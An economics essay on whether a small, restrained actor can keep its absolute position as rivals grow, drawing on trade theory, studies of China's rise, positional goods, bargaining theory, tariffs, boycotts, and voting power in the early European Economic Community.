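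The United States has 100 workers, each of whom can make 2 units of good 1 or half a unit of good 2. China has 1,000 workers, each of whom can make a twentieth of a unit of good 1 or a fifth of a unit of good 2. The average American worker is ten times as productive as the average Chinese worker, but China's disadvantage is smaller in good 2. Without trade, each country splits its workers evenly between the goods. With free trade, the United States makes 200 units of good 1, China makes 200 units of good 2, and each country trades half its output for half of the other's.

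Samuelson measured real income as √(*xy*), the geometric mean of the two quantities consumed. He then considered two ways China might become more productive.

| Situation | American income per head | Chinese income per head |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Free trade, after China becomes 4 times as productive in good 2 | 2.0 | 0.20 |
| Free trade, after China becomes 16 times as productive in good 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

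China ends up equally well off in the last two rows. When it improves at making its own export, Americans get four times as much of good 2 for each unit of good 1, and their income doubles. When it improves at making America's export, each country can make 4 units of good 1 for every unit of good 2 it gives up. Neither then has any reason to trade, so American income falls back to the self-sufficiency limit, even though no American worker has become less productive.

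This case is extreme because all trade disappears, so Samuelson added an example in which trade increases. It includes a third good, which both countries at first make in equal quantities. China then doubles its productivity in that good, and the United States stops making it and imports it. World income rises by about 19%, but American income falls by 20.6%, and the American share drops from a half to a third. The United States still gains from trade, since without it American income would be about 33 by the same measure, compared with 53 before the change and 42 after it.

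Samuelson thought leading regions had often suffered this sort of loss, as New England did when the American textile industry moved to the lower-wage South. He described it as a headwind that usually slows a leader's growth without reversing it. He also warned that a country trying to protect itself with tariffs might harm itself more than its competitors had.

His example can also show that being small is sometimes an advantage. Samuelson noted that if China had fewer people relative to the United States, it would be richer per head and Americans would gain less from trade. With his original productivities, cutting the Chinese workforce from 1,000 to 250 would double income per head in China from 0.10 to 0.20, because good 2 would be scarcer and fetch four times the price. American income would fall to 0.5, and China would get all the gains from trade.

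An actor may thus benefit even as its share shrinks if its rivals grow by adding people who make the same things as before, because it gains customers and no new competitors. It is in danger if rivals learn to make what it sells, and a restrained actor that has given up new methods cannot easily switch to another product.

Growth can even hurt the country that grows. If people need a fairly fixed amount of good 2 and will pay little for more, a fourfold increase in its output can lower the price so far that China ends up poorer. Samuelson calculated that China's share of world income could fall from a half to a fifth in this case.

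### How large the effects have been

A decade before Samuelson's article, Paul Krugman (1994) accepted in *Competitiveness* that worsening terms of trade could in principle lower a country's living standards, but denied that this was happening to any important degree in the leading economies. He also rejected the comparison, often made by politicians at the time, between countries and companies fighting for customers. Coca-Cola's workers buy almost nothing from Pepsi, he argued, whereas the big industrial countries are one another's best customers and suppliers.

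He tested the idea by comparing two measures of American output per hour of work. Real GNP measures how much the country produces, while command GNP values exports by the imports they pay for, and so measures how much the country can buy. If foreign competition were eroding the terms of trade, command GNP would grow noticeably more slowly than real GNP.

| Period | Annual growth in output per hour | Annual growth in purchasing power per hour |
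|---|---|---|
| 1959–73 | 1.85% | 1.87% |
| 1973–90 | 0.73% | 0.65% |

The gap in the later period totals about 1.4% over seventeen years. Almost all of the slowdown in purchasing power came from slower productivity growth at home. Krugman reported similar results for Europe and Japan, and concluded that Japanese growth might reduce America's status but had hardly affected its standard of living.

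These figures are reassuring mainly for large economies. American exports were only about 10% of output, so even a substantial fall in their price would have had a modest effect. The calculation also measures the whole change in the terms of trade, whatever caused it. To find out what one country's growth does to others, we need to compare the world as it was with a world in which that country had not grown.

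Economists have used China's rise to make that comparison. In *A Global View of Productivity Growth in China*, Hsieh and Ossa (2016) used data on factories, prices and employment to estimate how much more productive each Chinese industry became between 1995 and 2007. They then put these estimates into a model of the 14 largest economies and the rest of the world, and changed only Chinese productivity. This is close to the test needed for the persistence argument, because one rival grows while everyone else's productive abilities stay fixed.

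In the version of the model that allows firms to enter and leave industries, Chinese welfare rose by 254%. Average welfare in other countries fell by 0.03%, and none of them gained or lost more than 0.23%. In a version with a fixed number of firms, average welfare outside China rose by about 0.02%.

Hsieh and Ossa gave two reasons for such small effects. First, Chinese imports made up only 1.3% of spending in 2007, averaged across countries, so halving their prices would have saved buyers about 0.65% of their budgets. Second, China's progress was not concentrated in either the goods it exported or the goods it imported, so gains and losses largely cancelled out.

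Di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang (2014), in *The Global Welfare Impact of China*, tested Samuelson's case more directly. They built a model of 75 economies and 19 manufacturing sectors and simulated two kinds of future Chinese growth, each raising average productivity by 14%. In one, every sector improved equally. In the other, China caught up fastest in the sectors where it was weakest, the pattern that hurts the United States in Samuelson's example.

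The other 74 countries gained an average of 0.42% from the lopsided growth and only 0.01% from the balanced growth. The United States also gained more from the lopsided growth, even though it made China more like the United States. Samuelson's result depends on having only two countries. When there are many, the effect on a country depends on how China compares with all the suppliers that country buys from. Many countries are good at making clothes, which was one of China's strengths, but few are good at making computers and office machinery. Chinese progress in computers therefore makes a scarce product cheaper for almost everyone.

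Some countries can still lose. When di Giovanni and colleagues compared the actual world with one in which China did not trade, the average country gained 0.13% from China's trade, but nine of the 75 were worse off. Honduras lost the most, at 0.27%, followed by El Salvador at 0.21%. Both sell clothing to the United States, where they compete with Chinese factories.

Huang and colleagues used data on trade, GDP and population to estimate each country's productivity and trade costs over a longer period, from 1960 to 2020. They asked how the United States would have fared in 2020 if Chinese productivity had stayed at earlier levels. China's growth substantially reduced the American share of world GDP, mostly because it made the total larger. It raised American welfare, but by less than 0.2%. Japan's rapid growth in the decades after 1960 also reduced the American share and raised American welfare.

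That result is of little use for judging Samuelson's mechanism, because the model gives each country a single industry, so China cannot become better at making America's exports in particular. The size of the effect is similar to that in the other studies, and Huang and colleagues found that a country's own productivity growth matters far more than other countries'.

Goldman Sachs' *China's Economy is Forecast to Grow Faster Than Expected in 2026* (2025) gives a less optimistic estimate. Each percentage point of Chinese growth driven by exports might take 0.1 to 0.3 points off growth in other economies, with producers of advanced goods in Europe and Japan hit hardest. This estimate covers lost output and does not subtract what buyers save on cheaper Chinese cars and semiconductors.

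### Gains for the country, losses for the town

A national average may be a poor guide to how a restrained minority fares, because such a minority is usually more like a town or an occupation than a country. AEI's *The China Shock, Revisited (Again)* (2025) sets the national gains found by Huang and colleagues beside work by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, who found lasting unemployment and lower earnings in the American regions that competed most directly with Chinese imports. Households across the country gained a little from cheaper goods, while places that had specialised in furniture or toys lost heavily.

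How China's growth affected people depended largely on what they owned or knew how to do. Kleinman, Liu and Redding found in 2020 that in resource-rich developing economies, mining, farming and basic metals gained most from that growth. The owner of a copper mine was like the landowner in the two-good example, because Chinese factories needed copper and could not make more of it. In nearby South-East Asian countries, the industries that gained most were those that supplied parts to Chinese factories or bought parts from them, such as electrical equipment.

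Coxhead, Strutt and colleagues (2026), in *The 'China Shock' and middle-income economies*, simulated the effects of China's move into products that need skilled labour. The world prices of many such goods have fallen. In the simulation, skill-intensive industries shrink in almost every other industrialising middle-income country, wages for less skilled workers rise, and the extra pay for skill declines. Nobody can steal an engineer's training, so it is about as secure as a holding can be, but it earns less when China trains millions more engineers.

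The national effects are small largely because countries produce most of what they consume, so they may not stay small in the distant future. A rival that grew a thousandfold might come to supply nearly everything a small country consumed. That could make the country much richer, but it would also have far more to lose if its terms of trade later worsened. The model used by Huang and colleagues has labour as its only input and leaves out land, so it cannot show what happens when a vastly richer rival starts to bid for things in fixed supply.

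### Goods that growth cannot multiply

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods whose supply cannot grow with the economy, or which become less useful as more people have them. A cottage by a quiet lake is positional because there are only so many lakes, and each new cottage makes the lake less quiet. Hirsch argued that as societies get richer and ordinary goods become plentiful, people spend more of their effort competing for positional ones, though they cannot all succeed.

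When markets allocate a good of this kind, the amount each person gets depends on their share of total wealth. If everyone spends the same fraction of their wealth on lakeside cottages, each person's share of the cottages equals their share of total wealth. The manufacturer in the two-good example starts with 25% of the wealth and consumes 25% of the land services. When its share of wealth falls to 2.5%, so does its share of the land services, and because the total hasn't changed, it consumes a tenth as much as before. The premise of absolute interests therefore fails for anyone who has to buy such a good, even if they feel no envy and don't care about status.

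The pressure grows if the rich lose interest in extra manufactures, since a fast-growing rival with more machines than it can use may be willing to pay almost any price for a beautiful valley. In the example, people devote half their wealth to land services. If they devoted 90% instead, the price with 20*y* in existence would be 90 rather than 10.

An owner that already has the valley is much better off. It can keep the valley, or sell it and become very rich by its former standards. A restrained actor can therefore protect itself by buying the positional goods it will need before its rivals outgrow it. This works best if the actor knows what it will want and does not expect to become more numerous.

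Amish farms are secure, and rising land prices have made many Amish landowners wealthy on paper. But Amish families are large, so each generation needs more farms and has to compete with developers and other farmers to buy them. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, expensive land is one reason many Amish men now work in carpentry or small manufacturing and some families have moved to cheaper states. Although the parents still own as much land as before, their children cannot easily live the way they do.

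Some positional goods cannot be bought in advance, because rivals can reduce the value of such holdings by improving their own. A university degree helps its holder get a job partly because other applicants lack one. If most applicants later have two degrees, the holder still has the degree but loses much of the advantage it gave. The same is true of a place near the front of a queue or a reputation as the best restaurant in town.

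How much this matters depends on what the actor wants. Someone who mainly wants food, warmth, medicine and books can buy them more cheaply as others get better at making them, but someone who wants to live on the seafront in a great city is competing with everyone else who wants to live there. Many people want both, so a century of growth elsewhere might leave them with better medicine but a less desirable place to live.

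### Small investors and market prices

Kogan, Ross, Wang and Westerfield (2006), in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders*, showed that a shrinking actor can still affect prices in financial markets. The discussion so far has assumed that it has to accept the prices its larger neighbours produce, which is natural because someone who buys a thousandth of the world's wheat should not have much effect on its price.

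Milton Friedman argued that investors with mistaken beliefs would lose money to better-informed ones and so would stop influencing prices. Later economists tended to treat an investor's survival and its influence on prices as the same question. Kogan and co-authors separated the two, using a model in which one group of investors knows how fast the economy tends to grow and the other is too optimistic or too pessimistic about it. In this model, the mistaken group can still significantly affect prices even as its share of wealth shrinks towards zero.

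An investor with little wealth can move prices by betting on very unlikely events. Suppose that investors can buy claims to grain that pay out only if there is a drought, and that each spends a fraction of its wealth on them equal to how likely it thinks a drought is. Total wealth is 100. If everyone puts the chance at 1%, they spend 1 in total on drought claims. If a pessimist who owns 1% of the wealth instead puts the chance at 50%, it spends 0.5 and everyone else spends 0.99, for a total of 1.49. The pessimist has raised the price of drought claims by about half, and if the drought comes, it will own a third of the grain.

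In this example, the effect fades if the pessimist becomes much poorer and nothing else changes. It can last in the full model because risk-averse investors care a great deal about extreme outcomes, however unlikely. Those outcomes can account for much of an asset's price today, and they are the ones in which the vanishing investor would be rich.

Kogan and co-authors studied investors who were mistaken, whereas a restrained actor may simply be cautious. But an actor that is unusually averse to disaster would also put much of its wealth into protection against it, so it might affect what everyone pays for insurance even if it lost share in every ordinary year.

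Influence of this kind does not necessarily help the actor that has it. The pessimist raises the price of drought claims by buying them, so it gets fewer for its money than it would if its purchases didn't move the price. A large trader can sometimes profit from its effect on prices by buying or selling less, but the pessimist's effect comes from how much it wants one particular thing.

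## Bargaining power: fallbacks, alternatives and size

A farmer who sells wheat takes the market price because thousands of other farmers sell the same thing, but one who sells milk to the only dairy in the valley has to bargain. If a batch of milk is worth 30 to the farmer, who could make butter from it, and 50 to the dairy, any price between 30 and 50 leaves both better off. Bargaining theory suggests that even if the dairy's owner is a thousand times as rich as the farmer, that wealth alone would not push the price close to 30, though other things might.

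A party's fallback is what it has if there is no deal. The surplus is how much more the parties have in total with a deal than without one. Here, the farmer's fallback is butter worth 30, and the surplus is 20.

### Dividing a surplus between two parties

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two rational people who know each other's preferences would divide a surplus. He set out conditions that a solution should meet:

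- No other available agreement would make both parties better off.
- If the parties are in mirror-image positions, they gain equally.
- Ruling out agreements that the parties would not have chosen anyway makes no difference.
- The units in which we measure each party's utility make no difference.

Nash proved that the only outcome that meets all these conditions is the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility over their fallbacks. At that point, moving a little money from one party to the other would raise the recipient's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the other party's.

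Suppose A has 10 and B has 1,000 without a deal, and a deal between them adds 20. If each values every extra unit of wealth the same, the Nash bargaining solution maximizes the product of their gains, *x*(20 − *x*), where *x* is A's gain. The product is largest when *x* is 10, so they split the surplus equally even though B is a hundred times as rich.

People usually value an extra unit less as they get richer. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, and the product becomes ln((10 + *x*)/10) × ln((1,020 − *x*)/1,000). It is largest when *x* is about 8.6, which leaves about 11.4 for B. A settles for less because it would suffer more if the talks failed.

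We can use the same formula to see what happens to A as B grows and A's own holdings stay at 10.

| B's fallback | A's share of all wealth before the deal | A's gain from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 100 | 9% | 8.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 8.5 |

A loses about 15% of its gain as its holdings become negligible relative to B's, and most of that loss occurs by the time B is ten times as rich as A. Being poor in absolute terms reduces A's gain more. If A had only 1 to fall back on, it would get about 6.1 from a B with 1,000. These figures support the persistence argument, since A's bargaining position depends mainly on its absolute holdings.

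B's growth may also create more to bargain over. If B grew to 10,000 and the surplus rose to 200, A would gain about 61. That is a smaller fraction of the surplus than before, but about seven times as much wealth.

Nash made two assumptions that favour A. He assumed that the parties are equally skilled at bargaining, but a company that signs a thousand milk contracts a year soon learns how little farmers will accept. He also assumed that neither party can affect the other without its consent. This assumption is stronger than security from attack, because it rules out tariffs and closed roads as well as robbery.

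### When one party can replace another

B's position is much stronger if it has someone else to deal with. Suppose there are two identical small parties, A1 and A2, and B needs a deal with only one of them to produce the surplus of 20.

If B agrees to give A1 a gain of 10, A2 gets nothing, so A2 would do better by offering B the same deal for a gain of 9. A1 can then offer to accept 8, and the bidding continues until B has the whole surplus. The core is game theorists' term for the set of outcomes that no group could improve on by making its own arrangements. Here the core contains only one outcome, in which B gains 20 and the small parties gain nothing.

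In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a different way to value each party's position. The parties arrive one at a time, and each gets the average, over all possible orders, of what its arrival adds to what the group can produce. B adds 20 unless it arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, so its average is 13.3. A1 adds 20 only if B arrives first and A1 second, which happens in one of the six orders, so its average is 3.3, and A2's is the same.

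The core contains the outcomes that would survive unlimited counter-offers. *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining* (Roth, 1978) treats the Shapley value as what playing the game is worth to someone who is neutral about its strategic risks. A small party might do better than the core implies if B is in a hurry, or if A1 and A2 cannot easily find out about each other's offers. On either measure, a small party gets much less than the 10 it would get if B had no alternative.

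More competitors make each small party worse off. With nine identical small parties, the Shapley value gives B 18 and each small party about 0.2. But none of these calculations uses anyone's wealth. If one small party could supply either of two giant firms but not both, the giants would bid against each other, and the small party would get the whole surplus in the core.

As with prices, the effect of growth elsewhere on an actor's bargaining power therefore depends on whether that growth brings more customers or more competitors. The actor also loses bargaining power if its potential partners merge into one.

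### Patience

In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein published a model of the course of the negotiations, which Nash had not described. Two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Delay hurts both because they would rather have the money sooner.

Suppose the surplus is again 20. A values money received in the next round at 80% of money received now, while B, which is more patient, values it at 95%. Let *a* be what A keeps when A makes the offer, and *b* what B keeps when B makes it. Each has to offer just enough that the other gains nothing by waiting, so *a* = 20 − 0.95*b* and *b* = 20 − 0.8*a*. Solving these gives *a* as about 4.2 and *b* as about 16.7. If B goes first, it offers A 3.3, and A accepts at once. If A had been as patient as B, it would have received 9.7.

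Wealthier actors are often more patient. A rich company can leave a contract unsigned for a year, while a poor family may need the money before winter. But a restrained actor that falls behind may still be patient, depending on why it fell behind. An actor that fell behind by spending its income instead of saving it is impatient in Rubinstein's sense, and may also get worse terms in its bargains. A community that refuses certain machines, and falls behind as a result, may be able to wait longer than a heavily indebted rival if it keeps two years' grain in store.

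People do not follow the model exactly. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* examines bargaining between players with unequal patience and finds that learning and fairness influenced the outcome alongside rational calculation. The players' behaviour was consistent with a bias towards refusing unequal offers. Such a bias protects weak parties if the other side knows they have it.

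The parties can also hurt each other while they negotiate, as in a strike. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) extends Rubinstein's model so that each side's income during the dispute depends on what both sides do. In the extended model, sufficiently patient players may delay agreement and waste part of the surplus, even when they are fully rational and have perfect information. A small party with little to live on could find such a delay hard to bear.

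### Threats and dependence

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended his bargaining theory to situations involving threats, which matter because they change the parties' fallbacks.

Suppose A's 10 includes income from customers it reaches by a road across B's land. Closing the road would cost A 4 and cost B 1 in lost tolls. If B can commit to closing the road unless they reach a deal, the fallbacks become 6 for A and 999 for B. A deal would still bring their total wealth to 1,030, so the surplus is now 25. If both value every unit equally, each gains 12.5, and A ends up with 18.5 instead of 20. B gains the other 1.5 without closing the road or interfering with anything A owns.

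A can also weaken its own fallback by coming to rely on B. If it rebuilds its workshop to make parts that only B uses, it might have just 4 to fall back on. With B's fallback at 1,000 and the total still at 1,030, A would end up with 17. A should ask for a long contract before it rebuilds, because afterwards B could reopen the terms.

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of dependence between countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country can gain influence over its partners by structuring trade so that an interruption would hurt them much more than itself. In 1938 Bulgaria sent more than half of its exports to Germany but accounted for less than 2% of German trade. Germany could have found other suppliers of tobacco far more easily than Bulgaria could have found another buyer as large as Germany. The book attracted little attention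 at the time, as Barry Eichengreen recounts, but its ideas have returned to prominence under the name of geoeconomics.

According to Hirschman, a country that wants influence has reason to offer its partners good terms, because a partner that gains more from trade has more to lose. The political scientist R. Harrison Wagner pointed out in 1988 that a country cannot use the same bargaining power twice. In the example with logarithmic utility, A would accept a gain of 8.6. If A already gains only that much, B must offer something more to get a political favour as well. If B has been letting A gain 12, B can threaten to cut A's gain to 8.6 unless A grants the favour. A small country should therefore consider what a generous large partner might later want in return.

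In *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, Ritschl (2001) checked the German case against archival records of foreign exchange balances for 1938 to 1940. He found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. South-eastern Europe depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the regional pattern of trade resembled that of 1913. Exploitation generally began with military occupation, and was then massive. This supports the persistence argument, because the large losses came from conquest, which secure holdings rule out. But Germany might have extracted more through trade if it had been unable to invade.

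### Control of network hubs

Hirschman focused on trade between pairs of countries, while Farrell and Newman (2019) describe power that comes from a country's position in a network. Finance and communications tend to flow through a few hubs because users prefer to join a network that already has many members. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as an actor's use of its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

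Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. In 2012, European Union and United States sanctions required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Those banks could not simply move to a rival network, because the banks they wanted to reach were all on SWIFT. Restoring access became one of Iran's main aims in the negotiations over its nuclear programme and formed part of the eventual agreement.

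Farrell and Newman stress that this power is distinct from having a large market. If the Americans and Europeans could only have closed their own markets, Iran could have turned to other financial partners. SWIFT is based in Belgium, so the United States might have struggled to act against united European opposition in 2012. In 2018, however, SWIFT again disconnected important Iranian institutions under threat of American sanctions, despite the EU's objections.

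A government also needs suitable laws and institutions to use a hub. The United States collected enormous amounts of information from internet companies but made little attempt to cut other countries off, partly because it had committed itself to an open internet and had few legal tools for doing so.

A country can keep a hub while its share of the world economy shrinks, because networks are hard to move once everyone uses them. Britain is still one of the best-connected places in world finance, though its share is far smaller than it was in 1900. But a restrained actor that avoids new technology is unlikely to host the next hub, though it may also be less exposed to pressure through it. For example, disconnecting an Amish farmer from the internet would put no pressure on him, but disconnecting the bank that handles his milk cheques could.

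### Tariffs

A large buyer can lower the price it pays by buying less. When a big economy taxes steel imports, foreign steelmakers lose so many sales that they may cut their prices, in effect paying part of the tax. A tiny economy buys too little to affect the world price, so its own consumers pay the whole tax.

Kennan and Riezman (1988), in *Do Big Countries Win Tariff Wars?*, used a model with two countries and two goods to show that a country substantially bigger than its opponent can do better in a tariff war than under free trade, even after the opponent retaliates. Kilolo (2018), in *Do big countries always win a tariff war?*, was trying to explain why large economies would initiate most free trade agreements if they did better in a tariff war. He modified the model and found that the outcome also depends on how much of each good the countries need to consume.

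Ossa (2014), in *Trade Wars and Trade Talks with Data*, estimated the stakes using a model of 33 industries and seven regions, based on figures for 2007. He first let each region choose the tariffs that were best for it while the others did nothing. These results leave out the influence of industry lobbies:

| Region that raises tariffs | Its own gain in welfare | Average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
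| Brazil | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| India | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| China | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| European Union | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| United States | 2.3% | 0.9% |

Large economies do much more damage than small ones. As in other bargains, having alternatives limits the damage. When Ossa assumed that buyers could switch suppliers about twice as easily, the average loss in other economies fell from 0.7% to 0.2%.

When every region retaliated, all of them lost, by an average of 2.9% in the version with lobbying. This differs from Kennan and Riezman's result, probably because no region in 2007 was large enough to dominate the rest. Kennan and Riezman's model is a better guide to a world in which one actor has outgrown everyone else. A restrained actor in that world could not rely on the threat of a mutually harmful trade war for protection.

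When the United States raised tariffs on nearly all its trading partners in 2025, the size of a partner's economy was a poor predictor of the outcome. China retaliated and restricted exports of rare earths, metals that carmakers and arms manufacturers need and that are refined almost entirely in China. Within weeks the United States cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%. The European Union, whose economy is at least as large as China's, accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports without retaliating. It relied on American military protection and had no comparable export that it was willing to withhold. Switzerland's economy is about a thirtieth the size of America's. The United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in August and cut it to 15% in November, when Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in the United States.

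These tariffs did not clearly make the United States richer at others' expense. Researchers at Germany's Kiel Institute estimated in January 2026 that foreign exporters had absorbed only about 4% of the cost and American buyers had paid the rest. But the estimate covers a short period, and the effects in Ossa's model come largely through wages, which adjust slowly. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. Domestic law can therefore limit how a large economy uses its bargaining power, but a foreign country has little control over whether it will.

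### Boycotts and encirclement

A refusal to trade, like export controls on AI chips, leaves the target's property alone. If every other household in a village boycotts one family, the family's holdings are still secure, even if the boycott ruins them. The same is true if a rich neighbour organises the boycott by threatening to stop trading with anyone who does not join.

A party that imposes a boycott loses less as its target shrinks. In the logarithmic example, B gives up 11.4 by refusing to deal, about 1% of its wealth, while A forgoes a gain of 86%. At worst, A falls back on what it can produce alone. A boycott by many parties is harder to maintain because each could profit by trading in secret.

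A naval blockade, by contrast, violates security as defined, because it uses force against ships that carry the target's goods. Frozen bank accounts are harder to classify. In 2022, Western governments immobilised roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves without using force, and Russia kept legal title to money it could not spend. The reserves were claims on foreign institutions, so their safety depended on the laws of the countries that held them. An actor's holdings are safer in a dispute if it keeps them in its own possession.

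Encirclement is the most awkward case for the persistence argument. Suppose a developer buys all the land around a farm and forbids the farmer to cross it. The developer has used no force and taken no property, yet the farmer can no longer get to market or to hospital. Before the purchase, all the neighbours would have had to cooperate to cut the farmer off. Now the developer can do it alone, and can charge almost anything for a way out.

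It is clearer to say that the encircled farm is secure and the independence premise is false, because the farmer needs passage that someone else controls. Calling encirclement an attack would stretch the definition of security to mean safety from anything harmful that others do.

Many legal systems deal with this by giving the owner of a landlocked plot a right of way across a neighbour's land. The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea gives landlocked states a similar right of access to the sea, though they must agree the details with the countries in between. A restrained actor can also buy rights of way before its neighbours grow, as it can buy other things that will later become scarce. This protects it much better, provided it has foreseen which routes it will need.

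### What a small party can gain from others' size

Some goods benefit everyone once anybody provides them. Suppose a flood barrier costs 5 and would save each party 1% of its wealth. If B has 400, the barrier is worth only 4 to it, and nobody builds it. If B grows to 1,000, the barrier is worth 10 to B, which builds it alone. A, which has 10, saves 0.1 without paying anything. B's growth therefore makes A better off, even though A's share of total wealth shrinks.

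Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, applied this reasoning to NATO and the United Nations. They concluded that members would provide less than the ideal amount of a shared good, and that larger members would pay more than their proportional share. In 1964, according to figures in *International Alliances*, the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, Germany 5.5%, Belgium 3.7% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Portugal, which was fighting colonial wars in Africa, was an exception at 7.7%. Zeckhauser, in *Mancur Olson and the Tragedy of the Unbalanced Commons*, recalls that America was paying vastly more than its share even though it faced less of a threat from the Soviet Union than its allies did.

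But the small party depends on the large one's priorities. B will build the barrier where it protects B's land, and may build nothing if only A is at risk. Free-riding also becomes harder if the large party can withhold the benefit. In 2025, NATO's members agreed to aim to spend 5% of GDP on defence and related security by 2035, after years of American complaints and doubts about whether the United States would defend allies that spent too little. A restrained actor can rely more safely on scientific discoveries or the eradication of a disease, which are hard to take back.

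Small parties can also be hard to replace. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that chipmakers use to print the most advanced chips, so its customers include much larger firms. But ASML relies on American components, which helped the United States persuade the Dutch government to block sales of the machines to China. An actor that is indispensable to others may still be vulnerable to its own suppliers. It also has to remain indispensable, which is difficult if its rivals do more research.

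Small parties without a unique product can bargain as a bloc. When A1 and A2 compete to serve B, each can expect 3.3 by Shapley's method and nothing in the core. If they agree to negotiate only together, an equal split with B gives the bloc 10, or 5 for each member. B could then offer A1 a gain of 6 to break away, so the bloc needs a way to enforce the agreement. Kennan and Riezman suggest that the advantage of being in a large trading unit can help explain why countries form customs unions, whose members charge a common tariff to outsiders.

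Two parties get less by joining forces when B needs both of them. Suppose a railway company has to cross two farms to produce the surplus of 20. Each farmer can block the line alone, so Shapley's method gives 6.7 to each farmer and 6.7 to the company. If the farmers negotiate as one, they get 10 between them instead of 13.3.

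## A say in shared rules

Each farmer in the railway example can block the line only because the law lets landowners refuse to sell. Many countries instead let a railway company buy the land it needs at an official valuation. If parliament passes such a law once the route is known, each farmer loses the expected gain of 6.7. The farmers end up poorer because other people changed the law and they had too few votes to prevent it, even though nobody trespassed on their farms or broke a contract.

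### Rules that nobody can make alone

Secure owners still need to make rules with others, because what happens on one property affects the next. In the decades after the Second World War, sulphur from power stations in Britain and on the Continent fell on southern Norway as acid rain and killed the fish in thousands of lakes. The damage was a side effect of generating power rather than sabotage. Norway could not keep the rain out, so it needed the polluting countries to accept limits. Many European governments agreed in 1985 to cut their sulphur emissions, but Britain, one of the main sources, did not sign.

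Owners also depend on shared rules to set property boundaries, divide the cost of roads and courts, and settle which plugs or safety certificates other people will accept. These rules even determine what ownership includes. Under an old common-law maxim, a landowner owned the air above a field all the way up to the heavens. The Supreme Court rejected that maxim in *United States v. Causby* (1946). It ruled that the government owed a North Carolina farmer compensation for military flights so low that his chickens panicked and died, ruining his business, but that aircraft operators could fly higher up without paying anyone. Landowners across the country lost airspace that hardly any of them had used, whereas a similar ruling about groundwater would have deprived many of them of their living.

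### Taking property and redefining it

After a theft, the owner still has title to the property and can ask the police, the courts or allies to get it back. When the law redefines property rights, the title itself changes, and the police and courts enforce the new version. Legislation can move wealth in either direction, depending on who writes it. Bostrom describes unfair legislation as a subtle kind of robbery, carried out by powerful agents who influence governments to pass it. His proposals for protecting the agents who enjoy life also rely on legislation. A global authority would tax their more efficient competitors, subsidise activities worth enjoying for their own sake, and perhaps restrict what some agents may own.

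The enclosure of the English countryside shows how an owner's share of property relative to others can determine what happens to the property they already hold. Between about 1750 and 1850, Parliament passed some 4,000 acts that turned open fields and commons into private plots. It usually expected consent from the owners of at least three quarters of the land by value, so a few large landowners could push through an enclosure that most of the village opposed. Villagers who could prove a legal right to graze animals on the common received a plot in exchange for it, often a small one that they then had to pay to fence. Those who had used the common only by custom often got nothing. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer found in 2022 that enclosure raised crop yields and made landholding more unequal.

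Redefining property can also be just. In 1833 Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire, ending a form of property that should never have existed. Slave owners had many allies in both houses, and Parliament paid them £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending, but paid nothing to the people they had enslaved.

How much an owner can lose in this way depends on what it owns. If defence takes as few resources as the persistence argument assumes, an owner that guards its own granary can ignore a law declaring the grain public, because enforcing the law would take more resources than the grain is worth. Company shares, patents and rights of way are claims on other people, like Russia's frozen reserves, and a legislature can cancel them without having to overcome the owner's defences. Most large modern fortunes consist of such claims, so their owners have more reason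 than the granary's owner to want a say in the law.

### When a vote makes no difference

An actor is pivotal if it can change a collective decision by changing its vote or participation. Some voters are never pivotal. In 1958 the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had six members. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive, needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could never be pivotal on these proposals, because the other members all had an even number of votes and so could never total exactly 11.

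A proposal needed 12 votes to pass, so Luxembourg's single vote could have decided the matter only if the other five had cast exactly 11 in favour. Each of them had an even number of votes, so their total could never be 11.

For any one country, the other five can split between yes and no in 32 ways. The table shows how many of these splits make that country pivotal under the actual rule and under a rule requiring one vote fewer.

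| Country | Votes | Pivotal when 12 votes are needed | Pivotal when 11 votes are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, France or Italy | 4 | 10 of 32 | 12 of 32 |
| Belgium or the Netherlands | 2 | 6 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 0 of 32 | 6 of 32 |

The treaty gave Luxembourg one vote for about 310,000 people, while West Germany had one for every 13.6 million. But when 12 votes were needed, Luxembourg's vote could never change the outcome. With a threshold of 11, Luxembourg would have been pivotal as often as Belgium, which had twice as many votes.

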